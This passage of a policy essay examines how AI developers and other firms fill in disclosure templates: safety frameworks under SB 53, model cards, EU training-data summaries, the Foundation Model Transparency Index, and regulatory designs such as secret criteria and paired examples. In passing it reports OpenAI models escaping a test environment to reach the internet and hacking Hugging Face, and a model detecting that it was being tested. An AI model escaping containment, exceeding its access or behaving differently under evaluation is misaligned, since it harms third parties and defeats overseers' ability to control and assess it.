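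The strength of the allegation depends on what OpenAI promised. The OpenAI framework describes the tiers and says that the company reviews them when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports. But the framework stops short of promising to publish a tier for every model, and says only that OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI could argue that this leaves the choice to the company, and there was no tier to assign for manipulation.

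The Midas Project has a stronger argument under SB 53's requirement that a large developer publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and the results. Readers should be able to find this summary for Astra unless OpenAI didn't assess the model under the legal framework, in which case it has to explain how it followed that framework. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its Preparedness assessments are the ones the legal framework requires, under different labels.

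That answer works fairly well for cyber risk. The "critical" rating means that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, which is close to the legal framework's third tier, so a reader can translate one into the other. The answer works less well for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, which leaves readers no rating to translate. The gap was especially noticeable because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

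OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately. Under the EU Code, developers send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and the public may not see all of it. If OpenAI's report includes the tiers, the company is using its legal framework but telling the public too little. If OpenAI never assigned tiers, the framework describes a process the company didn't carry out, and its text would be closer to Cedar's paragraph.

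Even so, the Midas Project could compare the company's description of its process with a series of documents that the process should have produced, which Alder and Cedar's readers can't do.

The group had earlier complained about a different rule. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

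OpenAI may well have intended this from the start. But it explained what the rule meant in the same report that applied it to a finished model, so readers couldn't check whether the intention came before the result. Developers could avoid this problem by clarifying their rules before they know which reading would suit them.

### What California has done since

The Midas Project can't enforce SB 53, because the law leaves penalties to the attorney general. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His department was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was also monitoring whether AI companies obeyed California's laws.

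On November 15, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state framed the case around cybersecurity incidents, not missing risk tiers, so it may not settle what a developer must do to follow its own framework.

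SB 53 did not cover the hack, which the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. Lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

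Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also cover safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that operates in all three states and in Europe has good reason to write one general text that satisfies every law.

California may also rely less on rules that developers write for themselves. On November 18, the Governor of California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would make it harder for a developer to avoid a violation by promising little. They would also give developers a more detailed official text to match, and the state would need a way to check whether a developer that repeats a standard also meets it.

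## Model cards and the forms behind them

A frontier safety framework mostly describes what a developer intends to do with its most capable models. A model card describes one model the developer has already built, including its purpose, training data and test results. Anyone with access to the model can check some of this information, so outsiders should have a better chance of noticing when a model card matches a template but not the facts.

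### A page or two about one model

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal had nine sections, including training data, evaluation data, metrics and ethical considerations. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) explains that each card was supposed to be a page or two long, with test results broken down by demographic group.

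The proposal for model cards included two finished examples, one for software that detects smiles in photographs and one for software that detects toxic comments. No regulator had approved these examples, and copying them brought no legal protection. Developers also couldn't copy the most useful part, the test results. To report how often a smile detector fails on older and younger faces, a developer has to test it on both or fabricate the numbers.

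Some later cards are far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages.

### Which sections developers filled in

The largest study of model cards looked at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models there in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

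Liang and colleagues used software to search each card for keywords that indicated a particular section. For example, a mention of CO2 counted towards a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All cards with the section | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 percent | 81 percent |
| Limitations | 17.4 percent | 39 percent |
| Evaluation | 15.4 percent | 47 percent |
| Citation | 14.4 percent | 67 percent |
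| Environmental impact | 2.0 percent | 9 percent |

Developers mostly filled in the training section, which was the easiest for them. Someone who has just trained a model already has the training settings, but has to do extra work to evaluate the model or find its weaknesses. The share of cards with a training section also rose over time, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections fell.

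A keyword search doesn't measure the quality of a section, and it may miss a developer who describes a model's weaknesses in unusual words. But it did reveal some copying. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 (about 85 percent) exactly matched text from two tools that build models automatically and write part of the card, which leaves only 97 with a section from another source.

This copying may be harmless. If a tool measures the emissions from each training run and inserts the figure into a stock sentence, the figure stays current without anyone having to remember to update it. In that respect, the stock sentence is more reliable than one a developer writes by hand.

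The disclaimers are harder to defend. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 89.2 percent of limitations sections for the most downloaded models, compared with 11.6 percent of limitations sections overall. Developers of popular models have good reason to include a warning, because more users might misuse the model, but the wording is boilerplate, like many of the warnings in company reports.

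### Do better cards attract more users?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes per card. The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. It then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

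Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the first batch rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models too. With only 42 models, the difference between the batches may be due to chance.

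If the effect is real, developers have a commercial reason to fill in their cards, but not necessarily to do so accurately. The experiment measured downloads, not the cards' accuracy. In 40 minutes, a writer can gather what a developer has already published about a model but can hardly test the model.

Later studies found fuller cards, although they used different samples and criteria. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80 had nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand why the model gives its answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a German study of models for government use, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act. The average score was 64 percent. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act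 in mind, scored highest at 90.5 percent.

### Three official forms

Developers now have to provide some of this information by law, and three official documents set out what to report. The EU Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which signatories fill in for the AI Office and for companies that build products on their models, but don't have to publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), issued in July, provides a template that every provider of a general-purpose model must use to publish a summary of its training data, even if it didn't sign the Code. California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report with each new frontier model and lists what the report must contain, but doesn't supply a form.

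| Document | Fields that demand facts | Fields that accept general prose |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Release date, number of parameters, computing power and energy used in training | Reasons for design choices, measures to detect biased or unsuitable data |
| EU training-data summary | Size range for each type of data, date of the latest data, names of web crawlers, yes or no for each kind of source | Handling of copyright, removal of illegal content |
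| SB 53 transparency report | Release date, languages, types of output | Intended uses, summary of catastrophic risk assessments, role of outside evaluators |

The factual fields prescribe only the questions, as do most of the boxes on the American bank privacy form. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* turns the training-data summaries into a dataset with one row for each answer, so readers can compare providers. This took work because providers publish the summaries in their own formats and no official register collects them.

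The prose fields cover much of what a worried reader would most want to know, such as how a developer assessed the risk of a catastrophe. That would be hard to reduce to a number or a yes-or-no answer. But a developer could fill these fields with boilerplate, such as a claim that it "takes a rigorous approach" to illegal content.

Even a factual answer, such as the amount of training data a company used, can be hard for outsiders to check. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the content, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater.

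### How developers answered the EU's questions

The training-data summary is the best place to see how developers treat an official template, because the results are public. The six-page template covers the provider and model, the sources of data, and how the provider handled copyright and illegal content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 measures of a good summary, based on how clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and understandable it is. By January 12, 2026, they had found only five summaries, none from a major developer.

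More summaries appeared as the start of enforcement on August 2 approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most of the summaries the lab had found earned a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, includes two of the three researchers who developed the measures. It has since found 80 summaries and graded 64, and it believes another 46 models should have one.

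The grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* run from A+ to F, although every provider started from the same template. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, did best. The large American developers mostly got Cs and Ds. The comparison below uses the lab's findings on Google and Anthropic.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | One document for a broad family, such as "Gemma/Gemini Pro" | Separate documents for models in the same family |
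| Where to find it | A dedicated page, which the reviewers found by accident | A dedicated page, which the reviewers found by accident |
| Websites the company crawled | Not named | Not named |
| Grade for transparency | C+ (Gemini 3 Pro) | C (Claude Opus 5) |
| Grade for usefulness | C (Gemini 3 Pro) | D+ (Claude Opus 5) |

Anthropic's separate summaries often show important differences between its models, which is some evidence that the text follows the facts. A reader of Google's document, by contrast, can't tell which data went into which model. Even so, Google got slightly better grades. Phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a date made Anthropic's summaries less clear, because a reader can't tell when it collected the rest.

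The template explicitly asks which domains a provider crawled, but the lab found in August that no provider had answered. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which edition they had used, so readers can't look up the pages. Mistral didn't name its crawler, and website owners need that name to block it.

Other answers are too vague to be wrong. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it used the method. In the same section of its summary for Grok, xAI didn't mention removing images of child sexual abuse.

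Lawsuits could explain some of these gaps. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and a list of crawled websites might give other website owners evidence for similar claims. The lab found that none of the summaries mentioned a data source involved in a lawsuit over AI training. A developer that uses only openly licensed data is less likely to be sued, which may be one reason the small open developers did better. Other providers may answer the template's specific questions incompletely because they would rather risk a fine than a copyright suit.

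The lab concludes that most providers are trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The vague wording supports that, but the missing answers don't really fit, since a company that only wanted to tick boxes would have answered every question. The grades also depend on the lab's own criteria. *MÖVE* ranked Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS among the models tied for third in documentation. The lab gave Phi-4's training summary a D and an F, its lowest grades, and found no summary for GPT-OSS. A model can have a good model card and a poor training summary, so a single transparency score can mislead.

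In their *Recommendations*, Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to follow the template "closely, ideally exactly". This would make the summaries easier to compare, as long as providers copy only the headings.

### A checklist that companies could study

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better test of how companies respond to a published checklist, because it has scored them three times. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began the index in October 2023 with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the size of its training data. A company can earn a point for disclosing high carbon emissions, because the index scores disclosure rather than conduct.

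| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | The researchers | The companies | The companies (7) and the researchers (6) |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but the yearly averages are not directly comparable. The researchers changed who prepared the reports in 2024, and they changed the companies and the questions in 2025.

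The 2024 rise included real disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main model. Others stated that they hadn't paid people to create training data, which was easy to reveal but still new to outsiders. The companies probably wouldn't have published much of this if nobody had asked, so in this case a published checklist had the effect its creators hoped for.

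Companies gained some of the points by learning how to answer. In 2025, they could respond to their draft scores before publication. They clarified or added to their answers on about 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes nearly all of these changes to the companies' responses, but doesn't report how much of the gain came from new facts and how much from putting known facts in the required form.

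Another comparison suggests that taking part greatly affects a company's score. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that require something public, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights. The companies that took part were only somewhat more open on these, averaging 4.6 out of six against 3.5. Much of the rest of the 29-point gap came from facts that only the companies could supply.

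### Why the average fell in 2025

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74 percent. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The four companies scored for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI, averaged only about 22 points.

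Seven companies prepared their own reports in both years. Their average fell only from 56 to 54, so most of the fall in the headline average seems to come from changes in which companies took part and how. Individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

The new questions make even these figures hard to interpret. The old checklist awarded a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as empty as "text generation". The new one requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained the model for. A company could therefore lose points while disclosing the same things in both years, or keep the same score while disclosing more.

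The clearest evidence of a real decline, regardless of how the checklist awarded points, is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips, but for its newer model it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use.

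### What IBM did with the sample answers

The 2025 reporting form also included, for the first time, a sample answer for each indicator. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers became more standardized, and that almost all of IBM's answers matched the samples' formatting. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

IBM's answers contain facts that it couldn't have copied from the samples, although at first sight they look drafted to the template. It estimated that its Granite model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. It also gave separate test results for seven kinds of harm. IBM disclosed enough to earn a point on six indicators where no other company did. It seems to have used the samples to learn how much detail to give, and then supplied its own facts.

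Outsiders would need IBM's accounts to verify the cost it reported. The index's researchers check whether an answer contains the required information, but they have no access to a company's budget. A dishonest company could get the same point by inventing a cost in the same format. It would have to risk a false public statement, though, because a vague answer would get no point.

Anthropic's report had more boilerplate than IBM's. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Readers learn only that Anthropic considered the question and refused to answer, which a blank would not have shown. These answers earned no points, whereas general wording in securities filings can help a company in court.

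The researchers matched some of their new indicators to the EU's training-data template. Companies therefore have two reasons to answer the same questions, so if training-data scores later rise, we can't tell from the index alone whether the ranking or the law was responsible.

### Which statements about GPT-6 Astra can outsiders check?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a shorter safety overview and a launch page. The table lists statements from all three and shows how far someone outside the company could check them.

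| OpenAI's statement | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| It updated the card's section on alignment on September 9, six days after publication (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) | Yes, by comparing saved copies |
| Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) | Mostly, with access to the model and the test |
| Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real users (OpenAI) | Partly, by trying other requests on both models |
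| It built certain alignment tests only after training the model (system card) | No, except from the company's records |
| Finding no failures in its tests doesn't prove that the model is reliable everywhere (system card) | There is nothing to check, because this is true of any model |

Model cards are good for claims like the score on the reasoning test. If other testers gave Astra the same test and it did much worse, OpenAI would have to explain why. A false score would therefore be risky and hard to disguise with careful wording.

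The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to check because OpenAI drew some of the requests from its users' private conversations. Publishing them could violate users' privacy and let developers train models to handle those particular requests. An outsider can write similar requests, but a different result wouldn't prove OpenAI wrong.

The timing of the alignment tests may be the most important item in the table. If a company writes its tests before training, it might train the model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to, and readers would then learn little from good results about how the model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI added the explanation after publication, which helps readers interpret the results, but they have to take the company's word for the order of events.

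The caution in the last row is boilerplate, but it is worth including because readers could easily mistake a list of passed tests for proof of safety. In its card, OpenAI also tells readers to consider the failures it found and the signs that the model detected it was being tested, both of which are specific to Astra.

Outsiders can also check for omissions, as the Midas Project did when it noticed the missing risk tiers.

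In shorter cards too, the easiest statements to check are about what the product can do, and readers mostly have to trust the company on how it built and tested the product. The July 2026 model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) has fixed headings for inputs, outputs, architecture and training data. It gives the model's limits as 128,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, which a customer could test in an afternoon. For the architecture, it refers readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

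Corrections are some evidence that a company checks its text against its results. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed the reported setting at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from "max effort" to "high effort". It also corrected several charts that had the wrong model's name on them. These mistakes were small and few readers would have noticed them, but someone at Anthropic evidently checked the card against the test results.

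## Changing the examples and the questions

Anthropic seems to have checked its Fable 5 card against its own test results. A regulator can't count on every firm to do that, but it controls the examples and questions it publishes. Cedar copied the supplier paragraph because the regulator saw only the text, the sample showed which text would pass, copying was cheaper than scoring suppliers, and writing something else was risky. Better examples and questions can weaken the last three reasons, but they do little about the first, because the regulator still sees only what the firm writes.

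### The same words with two results

A paired example puts a disclosure that passes beside one that reads just as well but fails because of the facts behind it. The supplier regulator could print its two-sentence sample paragraph twice, as the filings of two different manufacturers. The first manufacturer scores its suppliers every quarter, and last spring it approved a second source 71 days after a bad score. The other sets its score threshold so low that no supplier could ever fall below it, and the regulator explains in a note that its filing fails for this reason.

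Firms can no longer learn from the examples which text will pass, because the same text passes in one and fails in the other. But the two examples have to differ in their facts. The patent office's Example 29 was also a kind of pair, but its two claims differed in wording, so applicants learned to leave out the diagnosis step. The IRS's two examples from December 2017 differed in whether the state had assessed the tax, so local governments and newspapers tried to find out when each jurisdiction assessed it.

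The IRS case is encouraging, but it didn't test whether paired examples reduce copying, and it seems no one has. Pairs should at least make it easier to read examples by analogy, as Morse and Osofsky recommend, because when two examples differ in only one fact, readers can see which fact decided the outcome.

The benefit depends on why firms copy. In the earlier calculation, 95 careful firms and 85 careless ones wrote the sample passage, so a firm with the passage had a 53 percent chance of being careful. Suppose 30 of the careless firms believed the words were enough. If they leave the passage out after reading the near-miss, the chance rises to 95 / 150, or 63 percent. If they keep the passage and start scoring suppliers, it rises to 125 / 180, or 69 percent. The other 55, including Cedar, always knew the passage was false and will file it anyway, though they will find it harder to claim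 they misunderstood.

Near-misses take more work to write than ordinary examples, because the regulator has to know how firms in the industry fall short. Near-misses also show dishonest firms what to hide. After reading this one, a manufacturer with a meaningless threshold would know not to mention the number.

### Questions that have no model answer

That manufacturer could not leave out the number if the regulator asked for it. The regulator could ask each firm for its threshold, the date of its last scoring round, the lowest score, who approved the most recent second source, and what has changed since last year's filing and why. These questions would replace the invitation to describe how the firm manages supplier risk. Cedar would have no approved answer to copy, and inventing dates and scores would be riskier than pasting in a paragraph because they could later prove false.

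The evidence for this design is better. Because bank privacy notices answer yes-or-no questions, a program could find contradictions in thousands of them. IBM followed the format of the transparency index's sample answers but supplied its own costs. When the SEC sends a company a comment letter asking about its own circumstances, the company's competitors seem to write more specific risk factors.

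Firms can still refuse to answer. When reviewers checked the EU's training-data summaries in August, no AI developer had named the websites it crawled. But the regulator can notice and pursue a blank more easily than a vague paragraph, which looks like an answer.

The question about changes is especially useful because it comes close to testing whether a company's text changes when the facts do. A company that kept its March 2020 paragraph about Covid-19 until 2023 would have had to state that nothing relevant had changed in three years. Some companies would have written that anyway, but coming from a cruise line it would have been obviously false.

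Lawmakers may also find it easier to agree on a question than on a duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that in July 2025 California's legislature amended SB 53 to make developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed that duty before the final vote. The law now requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. New York also settled on disclosure after fierce opposition to a duty, while Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. A developer in California can therefore comply by truthfully reporting that it used no outside evaluator. That information is useful, but it changes the developer's behavior only if customers, investors or lawmakers care about it.

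Detailed questions can cause problems for honest firms too. Alder may not want competitors to know which supplier got the lowest score, and an AI developer shouldn't publish the details of a security weakness. Small firms may not have the records to answer them. California hasn't decided how much detail to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

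### Secret checks and speeding drivers

Firms that know what a regulator will ask can focus on that and neglect everything else, as nursing homes did when report cards covered only some kinds of care. The regulator could keep some of its criteria secret or change them from year to year, so that firms can't tell in advance which text will pass.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when secrecy helps by comparing school tests to speed traps. Suppose a road has ten stretches and the police can watch two of them. Speeding on a stretch is worth $50 to a driver, and the fine is $200. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down on those two stretches. If they keep it secret, a driver has a 20 percent chance of a fine on each stretch, or an expected fine of $40, so everyone speeds on all ten, which makes announcing the better choice in this case.

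Now raise the fine to $300. The average cost of speeding on a stretch becomes $60, and secrecy makes drivers obey the limit on the whole road. Secrecy works when

chance of a check × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The same reasoning applies to pupils. Those who find learning hard may give up if the test could cover anything, so it is better to tell them exactly what it will cover. Pupils who learn easily will study more of the subject if the teacher is vague about the test. So a regulator does better to be open about what it will check when it has few inspectors, when penalties are low, or when compliance is expensive for firms.

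As a middle option with the $200 fine, the police could announce that they will watch two of the first seven stretches without revealing which two. A driver who speeds on one of those stretches then has a 2 / 7 chance of being fined, for an average cost of $57. Drivers obey on all seven stretches, compared with two under full openness and none under full secrecy. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) similarly found in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that occasional bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. A regulator with a small staff could name seven topics each year and check filings on two of them, without revealing which two in advance.

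### When a coin toss spreads effort

In Lazear's model, all drivers gain the same amount from speeding. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, studied what happens when people differ in ways that the person setting the rules can't see. In their model, an employee has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants both done, and pays according to a formula that adds up the measured results on each task.

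If the employee knows the formula in advance, the employer could pay more for the harder task, but the higher rate would also attract an employee who finds that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no such formula, or menu of formulas from which employees pick, gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

The employer can do better by publishing two formulas, each favoring a different task, and letting a coin toss decide which one applies. An employee who dislikes risk will then work on both, as a kind of insurance. In the simplest version, the task that loses the toss earns nothing. The difference between the effort on the easier task and the effort on the harder one is

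gap = ln(λ) / (r × β)

where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, r is how much the employee dislikes risk, and β is the rate of pay. If λ is 1.2, r is 4 and β is 1, the employee puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. A known formula with equal pay for both tasks, set so that the employee bears the same cost of effort, would get 0.45 units on the easier task and none on the harder one. But if r is below about 0.4, the employee takes the gamble and does only the easier task despite the coin toss.

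The employer has to compensate the employee for the extra risk, so the coin toss is sometimes not worth using. According to Ederer and colleagues, openness works better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if the employee finds both equally easy, if the employee isn't very worried about risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. The coin toss tends to work best when the employee's preference is weak but hidden, the employee is cautious, and the two tasks are worth much more together than separately.

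A large company can often absorb a penalty that would ruin a small one, so it may behave more like the employee who doesn't mind risk. Secret criteria could then affect small firms the most, and these firms also most need clear instructions.

Both models assume that people can get a good result only by making some effort on the thing the test measures, so neither covers a firm like Cedar. Cedar's lawyer could write a convincing paragraph on each of ten topics in an afternoon, and it wouldn't matter which two the regulator chose to read. Varying the criteria helps with disclosures only if the regulator checks the chosen answers against the facts.

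### Fair notice and the Federal Reserve

One objection to secret criteria is that firms can't obey a rule they aren't allowed to read. American banks have raised this objection to the Federal Reserve's stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and helps determine how much capital they must hold. Trade groups sued in December 2024, arguing that requirements based on the test should go through public notice and comment (American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*). Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, had also criticized how much banks' results changed from year to year (American Banker's *Bowman critiques stress tests for volatility, duplicity and opacity*).

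Another governor, Michael Barr, wanted to keep the details of the models private. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimated and temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer. He also expected banks to comment only on the parts of the models that raised their requirements. He noted that the Fed's proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate how much this would lower capital. He added that the Fed couldn't undo the disclosure if it turned out to be a mistake.

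In defense of disclosure, a statement from the House Financial Services Committee argued that if banks could improve their results without becoming safer, the fault would lie in the models. That is true, and publishing the models may help outsiders find such faults. But any model leaves something out, and a bank that profits from a gap has no reason to report it.

On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6–1, with Barr opposed, to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bao Yilong (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. Using two shocks keeps some of the benefit of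 varied criteria without secrecy, because a bank that arranges its trades to survive one shock may do badly under the other. It is too early to tell whether Barr was right about gaming.

Regulators can meet much of the fairness objection by telling firms what they must do and keeping secret only what will be checked. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the employee knows both pay formulas and the odds of each being used, but not which one will apply. Bentham, whom they cite, similarly argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole subject because they wouldn't know which part the exam would cover. A supplier regulator could publish all its questions and choose at random which answers to verify. Firms would know their full duty, and it is hard to see why they should also have a right to know which answers the regulator will check.

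Secret criteria are also easier to defend if they only decide whom to investigate. In an earlier dissent, *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025), Barr similarly said he could support separating the stress test from binding capital requirements if the Fed raised those requirements to compensate. The test could then stay flexible because failing it would no longer automatically impose a legal requirement.

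### An anti-abuse rule for disclosures

A regulator could also keep its example but add a rule against empty compliance, as in tax. A firm couldn't then rely on the example if its practice differed from it in a way that would matter to readers. This would make copying riskier, because a firm that copied the example without following the practice would lose its protection and perhaps pay a penalty.

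Laws against false statements already cover Cedar. The new rule would matter more for a manufacturer that does score its suppliers every quarter but has set the threshold so low that no supplier could fall below it. Its filing is entirely true even though the scoring has no effect.

There is no direct evidence that such a rule would improve disclosures, and the support for it comes mainly from theory and experience in tax. The partnership tax rule depends on the taxpayer's purpose, but Alder copied the sample to match it and save time, and did nothing wrong. A rule for disclosures should test whether the text matches the firm's practice, regardless of why the firm chose the words. Even then, Alder might add a page of qualifications in case some detail was slightly off, and its disclosure could become long and uninformative, as company risk factors often are.

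### Examples that expire

Published examples can stay in use much longer than they should. The patent office's antibody example influenced courts for about 16 years, and the bank privacy form still had its 2009 questions when auditors reviewed it in 2020. A regulator could give each example an expiry date, after which following it no longer counts in a firm's favor. Firms would then have to review their text and could no longer assume that old wording would pass.

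By itself, having examples expire mostly makes firms copy newer ones, but it also gives the regulator a useful test. Suppose the supplier regulator replaces its sample, changing the deadline for approving a second source from 90 days to 60. If 70 manufacturers change "90" to "60" in their next filing, the regulator can ask them when they changed their purchasing rules. Some may have learned from the new sample and started approving second sources faster. Those with no record of a change were probably writing to match the sample.

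The main danger is that the regulator won't have a replacement ready. Barr wrote in his 2025 dissent that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent more than five years putting its stress test models through notice and comment, and then never updated them. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he objected that the Fed was now freezing banks' capital buffers at outdated levels while its own models went through the same process. Examples in informal guidance are quicker to replace, but they give firms less protection.

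A regulator could instead label its example "not sufficient by itself". METR did this in effect when it warned that its sample safety framework might not reduce risks to acceptable levels. Such a label can have legal effect even in Morse and Osofsky's view, because they give examples the same standing as the rest of a regulation only by default. The label makes it less risky to depart from the example, because matching it no longer guarantees compliance.

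But a general warning doesn't tell firms what to add, and it removes the certainty that made the example useful to honest firms. A narrower label would be better, such as a note that the sample's description of scoring would pass but that each firm must also name its critical suppliers.

### Redrafting a promise to pause

An invented AI developer, Dogwood, shows how far the paired example and the firm-specific questions can go together. Its safety framework contains this sentence:

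> If a model shows dangerous capabilities, we may consider pausing its development, as appropriate.

Dogwood can't break this promise, because it wrote only that it "may" consider pausing. It can carry on training after deciding that a pause isn't appropriate, or without considering one at all. A regulator would struggle to address this by punishing violations. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, argued that monitoring and threats of punishment are poorly suited to overseeing how well firms exercise their judgment, and "as appropriate" leaves the decision to Dogwood's judgment. State law doesn't supply a stricter version either. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 included a duty concerning the full shutdown of dangerous models, but CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

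Suppose the regulator publishes a replacement:

> If a model solves half of the problems in our hacking test, we stop training it within 24 hours. The head of safety decides when to resume.

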